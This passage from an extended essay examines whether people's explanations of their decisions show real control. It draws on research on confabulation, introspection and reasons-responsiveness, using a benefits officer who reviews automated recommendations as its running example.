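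Researchers disagree about what counts as a fair test in these experiments. Newell and Shanks hold that researchers should ask promptly, ask about the information people used, provide good cues for remembering it, and remove any pressure to give a particular answer. In their view, only someone who fails under those conditions lacks awareness. Johansson and colleagues agree that more searching questions would have exposed more swaps, but they wanted to know what people notice in an ordinary conversation, without being warned. Petitmengin's interviews are evidence about what people can recover with expert help, but the claimant has to rely on what an officer writes without that help.

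### The interpreter

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied people who invented reasons for actions whose cause they could not know. Epilepsy surgery had cut most of the connections between the two hemispheres of their brains. Afterwards, a picture shown to one side of the visual field reached only one hemisphere, and usually only the left hemisphere could speak.

In a test from the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced his speech, had seen his left hand point to the shovel but had not seen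 the snow. He gave an explanation that fitted the choice, without any sign that he was guessing.

Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of behaviour after the fact, in healthy people as well as in patients. The test is vivid evidence that someone can confabulate a reason instantly and sincerely. But the patient had to guess because surgery had cut off the hemisphere that speaks from the information on which the other one acted. Most people haven't had this operation, and their speaking hemisphere isn't cut off in this way. Extending the conclusion to the officer would require separate evidence that she is also cut off from her reasons.

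The philosopher Peter Carruthers offers a more general theory that doesn't depend on surgery. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) outlines this interpretive sensory-access theory, which holds that we interpret our own thoughts much as we interpret other people's, with inner speech and mental images as extra evidence. Someone who silently said "those payslips don't match" on Monday therefore still has good evidence about her own decision that her colleague lacks.

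### People who knew how they had chosen

The strongest evidence against Nisbett and Wilson comes from a much larger set of experiments. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. In two studies the options were homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. In another they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards, the researchers asked the choosers how much they had cared about each attribute.

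To check these answers, Morris and colleagues needed an independent measure of what had guided the choices. In the standard model, a person gives each attribute a weight and adds up the results, so that the value of an option is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where x₁ is how well the option scores on the first attribute and w₁ is how much that attribute matters to the chooser. A weight of zero means that she ignored it, and a negative weight that she counted it against the option. If someone keeps taking the larger home even when its kitchen is worse, her weight for size must be greater than her weight for kitchens. Over 100 choices, the researchers could estimate all nine weights.

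Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts. A person may decide on one attribute alone, count every attribute she cares about equally, or note only which home is larger, not by how much. Only 40% of people used the full model without any shortcut. Morris and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had assumed everyone did, and so probably scored some accurate reports as errors.

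For each chooser, they then calculated the correlation between the nine weights she reported and the nine they had estimated from her choices. The average was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes, and a smaller number of those choosing films, used a single attribute and could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

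These results surprised the experts. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and senior faculty expected only 0.32. Pessimism like Nisbett and Wilson's was evidently still common in the field.

People were less accurate at reporting which shortcuts they had used. Depending on the study, between 35% and 47% got the whole combination right, compared with about one in six expected from guessing. In every study, most people misdescribed some part of how they had turned their preferences into choices.

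Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about plausible causes, so accuracy alone would not count against their view. Morris and colleagues therefore repeated Nisbett's comparison with observers, with conditions designed to help the observers. Each observer saw all the choices one chooser had made and earned a bonus for working out the weights and method behind them. The choosers earned nothing for accuracy but still did better. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes, compared with the choosers' 0.80, and about 0.32 for films, compared with 0.57. The choosers were also more likely to identify the right method, though by a smaller margin.

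By Nisbett and Wilson's own test, these people were aware of how they had chosen. It is less clear that they knew it by introspection. A chooser might instead remember how she picked her last flat, or know that she hates small rooms. Morris and colleagues think this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their chooser demographically did no better than others. They accept that the data don't settle the matter. Carruthers could add that a chooser who mutters "too much traffic" to herself may be interpreting words that the observer hasn't heard. This dispute matters less to the claimant than the result does. If the officer knows more about her decision than a colleague could work out, her testimony is worth having, however she came to know it.

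But self-knowledge was easier in this task than it was for the officer on Monday. The participants saw every attribute by name in a table. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say that they would be asked about it. The questions came as soon as the choices were over. Morris and colleagues warn that people may find it harder to report influences that are less explicit, and that in choices about other people they may prefer not to know about their own biases, or not to admit them. The researchers' estimates also assume that each person gave the attributes the same weights throughout.

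Participants were also describing a general policy when they said how much traffic had mattered to them over 100 choices. Nobody asked them why they had turned down a particular home. An officer's letter to a claimant is about the decision on one file. She may know very well that she gives more weight to earnings than to unanswered letters, and yet be unable to say what decided that file among sixty.

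Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it, including how much insight people believed they had into themselves. So even if most officers could explain their decisions well, the claimant couldn't tell which ones could by asking them how sure they were.

A difference in what people had to report explains much of the apparent conflict with Nisbett and Wilson. Morris's participants reported on considerations that they had in front of them and were trying to weigh, while the shoppers were supposed to report something they had never considered. People may know fairly well which considerations they weighed and still miss other influences. Morris and colleagues suggest testing this by shifting people's choices with subtle visual cues, as others have done, and checking whether people can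 report what changed.

### From self-knowledge to agency

Some writers go further and conclude that people are mistaken about whether they control their actions at all. In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), the psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that even the feeling of having willed an action is an inference. On his account, we have this feeling when a thought comes just before the action, matches it, and seems to be its only likely cause.

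Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested this by having a participant and an accomplice move a single computer mouse together, so that a cursor passed over pictures of small objects. Sometimes the accomplice forced the cursor to stop at a particular object, such as a swan. The participant rated her own intention to stop there as stronger if she had heard the word "swan" through headphones a few seconds before the stop than if she had heard it much earlier or just afterwards.

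The officer could acquire a feeling of control in much the same way. She reads a recommendation to stop the payment, thinks of stopping it, and clicks. Because the thought came first and matched the action, she may well feel that she decided, even if she would have accepted any recommendation. Her feeling is therefore poor evidence of whether she assessed the case. Wegner and Wheatley deliberately made the situation ambiguous by having two people share one mouse, and a feeling that misleads people there may be reliable when they act alone. Even if the feeling is always an inference, the inference may usually be correct.

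The philosopher John Doris built a more careful argument in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), based on what he calls defeaters. These are causes of an action that the agent would not recognise as reasons for it if she knew about them. Candidates near the top of a ballot, for example, tend to gain some extra votes, but hardly any voter would give a candidate's place on the ballot as a reason to vote for her. The argument has three steps. If a defeater caused what someone did, she was not exercising agency. If we cannot rule out a defeater, we are not justified in saying that she was. And psychologists have found so many such influences, and people notice them so rarely, that we can hardly ever rule one out.

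The conclusion is about what we are entitled to believe, and Doris does not argue that nobody is ever an agent. He avoids the scepticism by denying that agency requires accurate self-knowledge, and bases his own account on people's values and their conversations with others. But anyone who thinks that acting for reasons requires knowing what moves you still has to answer the argument.

One reply is that the first step counts too many causes as defeaters. The officer may have noticed the gap in earnings only because she had drunk a strong coffee. She would not call the coffee a reason to stop the payment, but it helped her respond to the file. To exclude such cases, Doris has to limit defeaters to causes that bypass or displace a person's reasons. Showing that a cause did that takes much more evidence than showing that it had some effect.

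The size of the effect also matters. Nisbett and Wilson asked students to memorise word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. So about half the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway. When an influence affects only some members of a group, the group result doesn't show which ones, and the others may have acted entirely for their own reasons.

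It can also be unclear whether the agent would disown a cause. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help a stranger in distress when other witnesses are present. Nisbett and Wilson report that participants in these experiments denied any such influence, however the researchers asked about it. "There were other people there" sounds like a terrible reason for ignoring someone who is having a seizure, but it may describe the same influence as a much better reason, "I thought that someone else had already gone for help."

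A critic might also object that Doris's standard is impossible to meet, since we can't rule out every source of error in perception or memory either. Doris replies that experimenters keep finding actual defeaters, whereas philosophical sceptics raise bare possibilities. His reply depends on those experiments, and other psychologists have failed to reproduce several well-known findings about unnoticed influences. Still, the argument puts the burden of proof in a sensible place for cases like the claimant's, because an office with good grounds to suspect that its officers click through their queues can't rule that out by producing a letter.

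### What the experiments say about control

The stocking study is a poor test of control because the four pairs did not differ in any way that could have given a shopper a reason to prefer one. She still had to name one, and habit or the order of inspection settled her choice. To find out whether she had control, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to put a hole in the rightmost pair and see whether she still chose it. If she would have switched, her choice depended on her assessment of the stockings in every way that mattered, even if her remarks about the knit were fanciful.

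The split-brain case supports the same point more strongly. The patient's explanation of the shovel was false, but a shovel was the right picture to choose for a snowy scene, and he would presumably have pointed to something else if the scene had been different. Whatever directed his left hand was responding to the scene, as the task required. One might hesitate to say that *he* was in control, because he could not say what his hand was responding to, but that is a doubt about who the agent is.

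In the experiments with swapped photographs, participants made their choice before the swap. A participant may have chosen the blonde woman because he likes blonde hair, and then praised the other woman's dark hair because hers was the picture in his hand. His explanation does not show that he ignored his preferences when he first chose. His failure to notice the swap does bear on his control, because he ended up with an outcome he had not chosen and did nothing about it. Similarly, if the officer decides to stop one payment and the software stops another, she can correct the mistake only if she notices it. If she would accept either outcome as her own, she has less control over what happens, even if she decided with great care.

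The bystanders are more worrying than the shoppers because they had a reason to act. The person in distress needed help just as much when others were present. But the evidence that something interfered with the bystanders' response comes from Latané and Darley's comparison of people who were alone with people who weren't. The bystanders' mistaken explanations matter because they show that the bystanders didn't know about the interference and so could not correct for it. The interference would still have been there if they had reported it accurately.

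Accurate self-report is no better as evidence that someone was in control. Morris's method could be applied to the officer's queue, with the system's recommendation as one attribute of each file alongside the earnings figures and the unanswered letters. If she gives all the weight to the recommendation and says so, her reported weights will match her real ones perfectly, but she will have shown no control over any decision in the queue. Morris's participants did control their choices of homes and films, to the extent that those choices changed when the attributes did. The researchers established this from the 100 choices, before they looked at the participants' reports.

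## The view that control must be tested separately

Whether the officer controlled her decision depends partly on what she would have done with files she never received. Philosophers who think of control this way hold that someone has to test what she would have done separately, even if her letter is accurate.

She could add to her letter that she would have refused the stop if the claimant had sent payslips. The people who chose homes and films in Morris and colleagues' experiments described their own priorities fairly well, so her claim deserves some weight. But it is a prediction about herself, and her manager could check it by giving her a file that includes payslips.

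### Readiness to step in

Harry Frankfurt introduced the idea of guidance in his 1978 essay "The Problem of Action", where he asked what distinguishes a person's actions from mere movements of her body. He looked for the answer in what would happen if something interfered with the movement, rather than in what had caused it. Behaviour is purposive, in his sense, when it would adjust to compensate for interference, but this isn't enough to make it an action. Carter cites Frankfurt's example of a pupil that dilates as the light fades. The pupil adjusts, but the person isn't the one adjusting it. A movement is under a person's guidance only if she is the one ready to adjust it.

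An agent can control something without adjusting it. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never intervenes. Di Nucci, defending the idea, stresses that the car still moves under the driver's guidance because he is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. Until the road bends and he has to steer, he looks from the roadside just like a driver who has fallen asleep.

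An officer can also be in control without intervening. Suppose she reads sixty files properly on a day when the system gets all sixty right. She approves every recommendation, so her record for the day is identical to that of a colleague who approved them all without reading anything. One day of uninterrupted approvals is therefore weak evidence of nominal review, though the evidence is stronger if the run lasts for months and the system is known to make mistakes. A "refuse" button on her screen puts her in a position to intervene, but it doesn't prove that she was guiding the decisions, because she must also be prepared to press it.

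But Frankfurt was writing about bodily movements, and the careless officer guides hers well. If her cursor drifted away from the button she meant to press, she would bring it back, but she wouldn't notice a reason to press the other one. The claimant needs a theory of control that covers the officer's readiness to respond to reasons.

### Responding to reasons

*Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) summarizes such a theory, which Fischer developed with the philosopher Mark Ravizza. The theory treats control as one condition of moral responsibility, and writers on meaningful human control of automated systems have since borrowed it. Fischer uses two car journeys to explain the kind of control he means. On the first, he steers to the right and could have steered to the left. On the second, he steers to the right in exactly the same way, but the steering has a fault that would have sent the car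 to the right whatever he tried. He never tries anything else, so the fault has no effect. Fischer says he has *guidance control* on both journeys, because he steers the car to the right rather than merely causing it to go there by sneezing. Only on the first does he also have *regulative control*, the power to make the car go another way. He thinks responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

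Fischer tests for guidance control by looking at the mechanism behind the action, which is roughly the way it came about. He holds the mechanism fixed and asks how the person would have responded to different reasons. She must be able to recognise reasons, which he and Ravizza call receptivity, and to choose in accordance with them, which they call reactivity. An officer who lacks receptivity might fail to see that a payslip closes the gap, while one who lacks reactivity might see this and still approve the stop to avoid filling in a form.

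Fischer and Ravizza require much more receptivity than reactivity. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) explains that receptivity must be regular, meaning that the person would recognise several reasons that form an understandable pattern. An officer who accepted payslips as proof of earnings on some days and ignored them on others would not meet this requirement. Reactivity can be weak, so the same mechanism need only lead the person to act on a sufficient reason in one possible scenario.

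The low standard for reactivity makes sense in a theory of responsibility. If the officer who dislikes forms would continue a payment when a court ordered it, she can act on reasons, and we can fairly blame her for ignoring the payslip. Fischer holds that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to others, though he admits that many philosophers are unconvinced. But the standard is too low for the claimant, who might have had a payslip to send but was never going to have a court order. The officer controlled the decision about him only if she would have reacted to the kinds of reasons his file might actually have contained.

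### Repeated success

Shepherd treats repetition as part of control. He says an agent has control over her behaviour if she is so constituted that, across a carefully specified set of circumstances, the behaviour repeatedly and flexibly matches her plans. His examples are people who have practised. A sushi chef makes the right cuts and rolls the right amount of rice for plate after plate. A tennis player repeatedly hits the same small patch of court and can take the pace off a volley while running and still find a difficult angle.

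Control of this kind comes in degrees and varies with conditions. Shepherd cites a basketball rule of thumb that a player who wants to make 40% of her three-point shots in games should make about 80% alone in a gym. Even an excellent shooter misses more than half of these shots in games, and a beginner occasionally makes one, so a spectator can learn little about a player from a single shot. Similarly, the claimant can learn little about the officer from a single correct stop.

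Shepherd also requires that the controlling mental states belong to the agent, not just to one of her sub-systems. Processing in the early visual cortex is plausibly under control, for example, but the person doesn't exercise that control. Similarly, the officer doesn't exercise whatever control the benefits system has.

### Deciding without a plan to follow

This account suits a volley better than a decision. As Shepherd (2014) pointed out in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, the tennis player knows where she wants the ball to go, but someone who has yet to decide has no such target. In a 1987 NBA Finals game, Magic Johnson had an open shot with six seconds left. He decided not to take it, and four seconds later made a hook shot from much closer. He had a definite idea of what success would look like when he made the hook shot. But while deciding about the open shot, he intended only to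 decide what to do, and that intention could not guide him towards one answer over the other. If controlling an action means making it match an intention, it is hard to see how anyone controls what they decide.

Shepherd argues that an intention to decide on whatever is best is just as open-ended, because it gives no guidance about what is best. Checking existing preferences won't always help either, since deliberation can change them, as when someone pictures an option vividly and finds it disgusting. Some philosophers conclude that deciding isn't something we do at all. Galen Strawson regards most decisions as a kind of rational reflex, and Wayne Wu is open to the view that they are the automatic end of a thought process that we do control.

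Shepherd compares deliberation to improvised dancing, using an example from Randolph Clarke. Sue intends to dance but has no plan to swivel her hips at any particular moment. When she does, the swivel is still intentional, because in carrying out her intention to dance she draws on movements she has practised and adapts them to the music. Similarly, the intention to decide what to do sets off a series of practised mental operations, such as imagining, comparing and hypothesising.

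These operations are partly a search for whatever is relevant to the choice. Shepherd describes Dave, who is choosing between whole and skimmed milk and has forgotten promising his wife he would stop buying whole milk. The promise matters to his choice even though he hasn't thought of it. If he buys whole milk and remembers the promise only when he sees her face, he may well feel that he deliberated badly.

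Forming an intention is one more operation in the series. A person does this when she recognises some indication that it is time to settle on a particular option, and Shepherd argues that she can recognise this only if she is attending to the option or to a reason for it. He proposes that the decision gets its specific content from what she recognises, so the earlier intention didn't have to supply it. On the careful Monday, the officer sets out to settle whether to stop the payment, compares the figures, notices the unanswered letters and, while attending to them, decides to stop it.

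This is a plausible account of how deciding can be an action, but an officer could satisfy it without controlling the outcome of the case. She might wonder for a second what to do, see the word "stop" on her screen, and take it as her answer. By Shepherd's standard she has decided intentionally, even if she would have done the same with any file. (Shepherd accepts that an officer who approves without a moment's uncertainty has merely acquired an intention, but adds that deliberation can be very quick.) To know whether the careful officer controlled the outcome, we would have to know what she would have noticed in a different file.

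### Control without a true explanation

Shepherd concedes that we know little about how we control our own mental operations. Most people can picture a blue chair and rotate it, but they would struggle to say how. Skilled people often can't explain how they do things either, so the lack of a good explanation doesn't show a lack of control. The table gives one case for each combination of whether the explanation is true and whether the agent had control.

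| | Control | No control |
|---|---|---|
| True explanation | Frank shoots his enemy for revenge and says so. He would have held back on learning that the man had five children to feed. | Insensitive Frank shoots his enemy for revenge and says so. His desire to kill was irresistible, and learning about five children would not have stopped him. |
| False explanation | A sushi chef says she used less rice because the fish was oily. In fact she was responding to the dampness of the rice, as she does with every batch. | The officer writes that she stopped the payment because of the gap in earnings. In fact she never opened the file. |

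The philosopher Carolina Sartorio devised the two Franks. In one version of the second case, *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* gives Frank an irresistible desire. Without that desire, a man who heard about the children and calmly judged that they made no difference would be acting on his own assessment, however appalling, and might well have control. When the second Frank has the desire, both men give the same true explanation, so even someone certain that it was true couldn't tell which of them had given it.

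The chef is mistaken about what she responds to, but she responds to it reliably. A customer who doubted her control over the rice could test it better by ordering ten more plates than by questioning her. Other skilled people may have no explanation at all. Sue, for example, might say only that the swivel felt right. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argued that people do some purposive things because they are aware of reasons for them and others without any such awareness. If so, someone who can't give her reason may still have been acting with a purpose. An office may require its officers to explain their decisions, since claimants are entitled to more than diners are, but that requirement is for accountability and doesn't test control.

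### How much a fluent letter is worth

How far a letter should change the claimant's mind depends on how often each kind of officer would write one like it. In an invented example, suppose an office has 100 officers who control their decisions and 100 nominal reviewers, so there is a 50% chance that the claimant's officer had control before any letter is considered. Suppose also that 95 of the controlling officers and 90 of the nominal reviewers would write a fluent explanation, since they all have the file and the rules in front of them. Then 95 of the 185 fluent letters would come from officers with control, so receiving one raises the chance from 50% to about 51%.

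Suppose the manager then alters a decisive fact in each officer's file and returns it, and 90 of the controlling officers but only 15 of the nominal reviewers change their decision. Of the 105 who change it, 90 had control, so a change raises the chance that an officer had control to about 86%. If the officer keeps her decision, the chance falls to about 11%.

Both results follow from Bayes's rule:

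odds of control after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence with control ÷ probability of the evidence without control)

The ratio in brackets is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, for the letter and 0.90 ÷ 0.15, or 6, for the altered file. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless, however impressive it looks. A poor letter would be more informative than a good one, because nominal reviewers are twice as likely as controlling officers to write one. It would lower the chance that the officer controlled the decision from 50% to 33%.

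The starting probability also matters. If only one officer in five had control, a fluent letter would raise the probability of control from 20% to 21%, and a changed decision would raise it to 60%. The letter would be stronger evidence in an office where fewer nominal reviewers could write one. If only half of them could, it would raise the probability from 50% to about 66%. The real rates would have to be investigated.

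### Altering the file

To run the test, the manager should copy the file, add payslips that close the gap and replies to both letters, and leave the system's recommendation to stop the payment unchanged. If the recommendation changed as well, a nominal reviewer would pass by following it. If he closed only the gap, a careful officer might still stop the payment because of the unanswered letters. He should put the copy in an ordinary queue without warning the officer, and make sure her decision on it doesn't affect a real payment.

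He also needs a copy with an irrelevant change, such as a different page order. A reviewer who refuses a few recommendations at random to look careful will sometimes pass the first test by luck, but will also refuse a stop in some files that deserve one.

The officer's letter helps a tester choose which fact to change. Suppose she wrote that the gap was decisive. If she still approves the stop when the gap is removed but the letters remain unanswered, her explanation was probably wrong. She may still have controlled the decision, and her response to the copy with neither ground in it would help to show whether she did.

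A test with a single altered file can still mislead, because a careful officer may miss a payslip late in the day and a careless one may happen to open the right file. With the invented rates above, and assuming the results are independent, an officer who changed her decision on two altered files would have about a 97% chance of being one of those with control.

### Explanations that would count for more

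An explanation is better evidence of control if a nominal reviewer would find it hard to produce. Suppose the officer writes that she suspected the employer's March figure included a bonus, called the payroll department that afternoon, and approved the stop only after a clerk told her there had been no bonus. The clerk remembers the call. If 40% of controlling officers and 2% of nominal reviewers could give an account like this (these numbers are also invented), it would raise the probability that she controlled the decision from 50% to about 95%. Without such an account, the probability would fall only to about 38%, because many careful officers make no calls and remember nothing in particular about one file in sixty.

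The call matters because her decision could have gone the other way at that point. If she remembered only a coffee stain on page nine, that would suggest she had opened the file, but she might have read every page and still been set on following the recommendation. She could also strengthen her explanation by saying how she decides other cases. If she writes that she never stops a payment over a one-month gap, the manager can check what she did in any of the other fifty-nine files that have one.

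### Testing a decision that is over

Nobody can go back to the Monday and swap the file, so any test comes later, when the officer may have become more careful, perhaps because of the complaint. But we often have to judge a capacity from other occasions. We can reasonably say that an unbroken glass was fragile because similar glasses break when they fall. Inferring the officer's earlier control from a later test is sound to the extent that she and her working conditions have stayed the same. The manager can also look at the range of files she handled before anyone complained.

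Fischer's instruction to hold the mechanism fixed raises a harder problem. Suppose the officer reads the first thirty files each day and clicks through the rest. She would pass about half the tests, but this wouldn't mean that she had half-control over the claimant's file, which she either read or didn't. To apply the results to that file, the manager has to know whether she read it or clicked through it when she made the stop. A later test can't show this, so he needs evidence from the day itself, such as where the file came in the queue and how long she had it open.

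### When the outcome could not have been different

In a 1969 paper, Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who decides for his own reasons to do something that another man, Black, wants him to do. Unknown to Jones, Black is watching and would have manipulated his brain to produce the same decision if Jones had been about to decide otherwise. Black never has to act. Jones seems fully responsible, and in control, although he couldn't have done otherwise. This is awkward for anyone who defines control by what would have happened in a different case, since Black would have ensured the same outcome.

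Fischer answers that Black's interference would have been a different mechanism from Jones's ordinary reasoning. If we hold that reasoning fixed and leave Black out, Jones would have responded to good reasons not to kill. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, gives another example. Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea, thinks quickly, and jumps in to save the child. If he had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have driven him into the water anyway. But he never considered it, so the guilt played no part, and he acted as freely as a man who isn't prone to such feelings.

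Suppose a second program at the benefits office would have stopped the payment even if the officer had refused to stop it. She may have judged the file carefully and controlled her own decision, even though the claimant would have lost his money either way. So the manager should test what she decides rather than whether the payment stops. The claimant has a separate complaint about the second program, which made her control useless to him.

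Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, argues that the Jones case conflicts with Frankfurt's own account of guidance. If Black took over Jones's brain, Jones would no longer guide what his body did, so the killing would not be his action. It would then be false that Jones kills Smith either way, so he could have avoided killing him. One could reply that Black might interfere only for an instant, like a passenger who grabs the wheel to take a particular exit and then lets the driver carry on. Jones would then guide much of what followed. But it would still be odd to say that the driver guided the choice of exit, which corresponds to Jones's decision.

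Sartorio raises a deeper difficulty. If Black doesn't matter because he never acted, why should it matter how Frank would have reacted to news he never received? *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* answers that we learn something about the state of mind that moved Frank by learning how he would have reacted. He acted on a belief he would have given up if given good reasons, and this openness to reasons is part of what makes it a normal belief. Black's presence in the background gives us no such information about Jones.

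Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, argues that an action is a response to reasons if they explain it in the right way, even if the action would not reliably have followed the reasons in other circumstances. The right kind of explanation accounts for the reason and the action together and doesn't break down into two independent explanations. If he is right, some true explanations show control. But the listener would still need to know that an explanation was of this kind, and the words alone wouldn't settle that, since the two Franks use the same ones. Altering the file could still provide good evidence of control, even if control doesn't consist in how the officer would handle an altered file.

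### Whose response it is

A process can respond to reasons without being the agent's own. Fischer points out that secret electronic stimulation of someone's brain could make her respond to reasons in the right way, so he adds a condition of ownership, that the mechanism must be the agent's own. The altered-file test can't establish ownership by itself. Suppose a colleague has installed a hidden script that reads each file and moves the cursor to the correct button, and the officer presses whatever is under the cursor. She refuses the stop when the payslips are in the file, and passes the test every time, without knowing anything about the claimants. To detect this, the manager would have to switch off the script as well as change the file.

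Fischer thinks that a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for acting on it. She must actually see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world, not just say so. This is a reasonable condition for blame, since an officer who knowingly adopted the script and stood behind its results could hardly disown them later. But taking responsibility would not give the officer an assessment of the claimant's file, and without one she can't have made the outcome fit the file. Fischer says he could give up this part of the theory without losing its main claims. Taking responsibility for one decision might still affect later ones, if it leads the officer to read the next file more carefully.

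## The view that explaining builds control over later decisions

Writing to the claimant may change how the officer handles her next file, even if her letter is wrong about why she decided the last one. She has now said in a signed letter that she stops payments when earnings fall short for three months and letters go unanswered. If the next claimant's earnings fell short for only one month and he answered every letter, she may find it harder to approve the stop without a second look. Several philosophers and psychologists think effects like this are a large part of what explanations are for. They accept much of the evidence that people invent their reasons, but think a reason invented for one decision can become a person's real reason for a later one.

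### Learning from one's own behaviour

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, asks why people would have evolved to make up reasons for what they did and then believe them. His answer starts from the idea that planning, which works out what to do from beliefs and desires, is only one influence on behaviour. People also act from instinct, habit and social norms, without any such calculation. Natural selection shaped the instincts, past rewards shaped the habits, and cultures tend to keep norms that serve their members. As a result, the actions they produce are usually sensible, and they carry information about the world that we may never have put into words.

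Cushman thinks rationalisation extracts this information. A person acts, works out which beliefs and desires would have made the act rational, adopts them, and later reasons from them. For example, an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that it pulled back because it believed heights were dangerous, it is wrong about the cause but has acquired a true belief. Cushman calls this a useful fiction.

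Many different beliefs would make the same act rational. Someone who recoils from a snake could conclude that snakes bite, or that they shoot crossbows. Cushman suggests that people choose between such candidates in a way that approximates Bayes's rule:

P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

The left side is the probability of a set of desires and beliefs, given what the person did. It is proportional to the probability that someone with them would act that way, multiplied by how probable those desires and beliefs were to begin with. A belief in snakes with crossbows would explain the recoil just as well as a belief in snakes that bite, but it is far less probable to begin with. Cushman doesn't claim that people do this calculation, and thinks that much simpler mental processes could give similar results.

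An infant already pulls back from edges, but Cushman argues that explaining why would make its behavior more flexible. Women in Fiji avoid certain seafood while pregnant or nursing. Most of these foods are toxic, but most mothers avoid them only because of the taboo. A mother who concludes that the seafood is dangerous can also work out that she shouldn't give it to her baby or to sick people. Similarly, a tennis player who always rushes to the net after serving might explain that she does it to win the point while her opponent is off balance. She can then stop doing it against an opponent who lobs well.

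This flexibility is the theory's main connection to control. Cushman mentions someone who switches on the light out of habit when entering a room where a baby is asleep. Someone acting out of habit doesn't consider the baby, but someone who thinks about what the light is for can weigh that purpose against waking the child.

An experienced benefits officer might likewise hesitate over files from one employer without knowing why. If she reflects and concludes that this employer's figures often arrive late, she can check the dates in future. But a habit is evidence only about whatever rewarded it. If the main reward for approving files quickly has been getting home on time, she could rationalise the habit by concluding that the system is nearly always right, even though nothing in the habit's history would support that belief.

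Commentaries on the article raised a similar worry. One of them, *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2020), objects that rationalisation introduces errors into the beliefs about the world that a person needs to plan and act effectively. Jake Quilty-Dunn cites an experiment in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews, although eating beef provides no evidence about whether cows have emotions.

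Cushman replies that one kind of rationalisation is self-serving and tends to make reasoning worse, while another kind improves it. He adds that experimenters usually trick people into acting randomly or badly and then study how they justify it, so those people have little to learn from what they did. This is a fair point about the experiments, but it leaves the helpful kind with little direct support. Cushman cites work in which people gave the right answer to a trick arithmetic problem and only afterwards worked out why it was right, but this doesn't show whether finding the reasons improved their next answer. He agrees that researchers still need to find out how often helpful rationalisation occurs.

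### Reasons that other people remember

Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, in another commentary on Cushman, argue that rationalisation mainly serves to protect a person's reputation. They point out that people feel less need to justify what they did in private. They also cite a study in which asking people to give reasons for their choices made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to. Both groups seem to have moved towards the choice their own society would most easily accept.

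Altay and Mercier argue that people act on their reasons in private, even if reasons are for other people's benefit, because a reason is also a commitment. Someone who explains a decision by citing a value tells her listeners that she shares the value and will keep following it, and she loses credibility if she doesn't.

The philosopher Victoria McGeer had already developed a broader version of this idea in "The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology" (2007). Philosophers often assume that we talk about beliefs and desires to predict and explain behaviour. McGeer thinks that we also do it to make ourselves predictable. She compares it to chess, in which a player can understand her opponent's moves because both have learned to play by the same rules. Similarly, children learn what other people expect of someone who claims to want or believe something. When a person's behaviour doesn't fit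 what she has said about herself, others ask her to account for it, and she has to make an excuse, apologise or change.

Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin applied this view to confabulation in 2015. On the usual account, a confabulator has misread her own mind. But if "I did it because he needed help" also regulates what the speaker does next, it can fail in a second way, because she may not live up to it. It can also succeed in this second way after failing in the first. (The philosopher Uwe Peters has since used the regulative role of reasons to contrast human decisions with those of AI systems.)

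Jefferson discusses an example from the philosopher Jesse Summers. A man gives money to a beggar out of fear, but tells himself he did it because it is good to help people in need. Around the corner he meets a second beggar. He now feels some pressure to give again, to find a difference between the two cases, or to add a condition, such as that he gives only when he has spare cash. The last two may just be ways of keeping both his money and his good opinion of himself. But if he really checks whether the second man is in need, he has gained some control, whether or not he gives, because his decision has begun to depend on need, as the first one did not.

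Other people can hold the officer to her stated reason only if they remember it and see her later decisions. The claimant is badly placed to do this, since he has one letter and will never see her other files. A supervisor who read her letters alongside her later decisions could do it. If nobody in the office does, whether she keeps to the reason depends on her own wish to be consistent.

### Acting to fit one's own account

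The wish to be consistent is central to David Velleman's theory of action. Jefferson draws on a 2000 essay in which Velleman argues that people want to make sense of themselves and to know what they will do, and that they can achieve both by acting in ways that fit their picture of themselves. Someone who thinks of herself as punctual, for instance, leaves the house on time partly because she would find it odd to be late. She may have had no good reason to think of herself this way at first, but the description becomes true as she acts on it.

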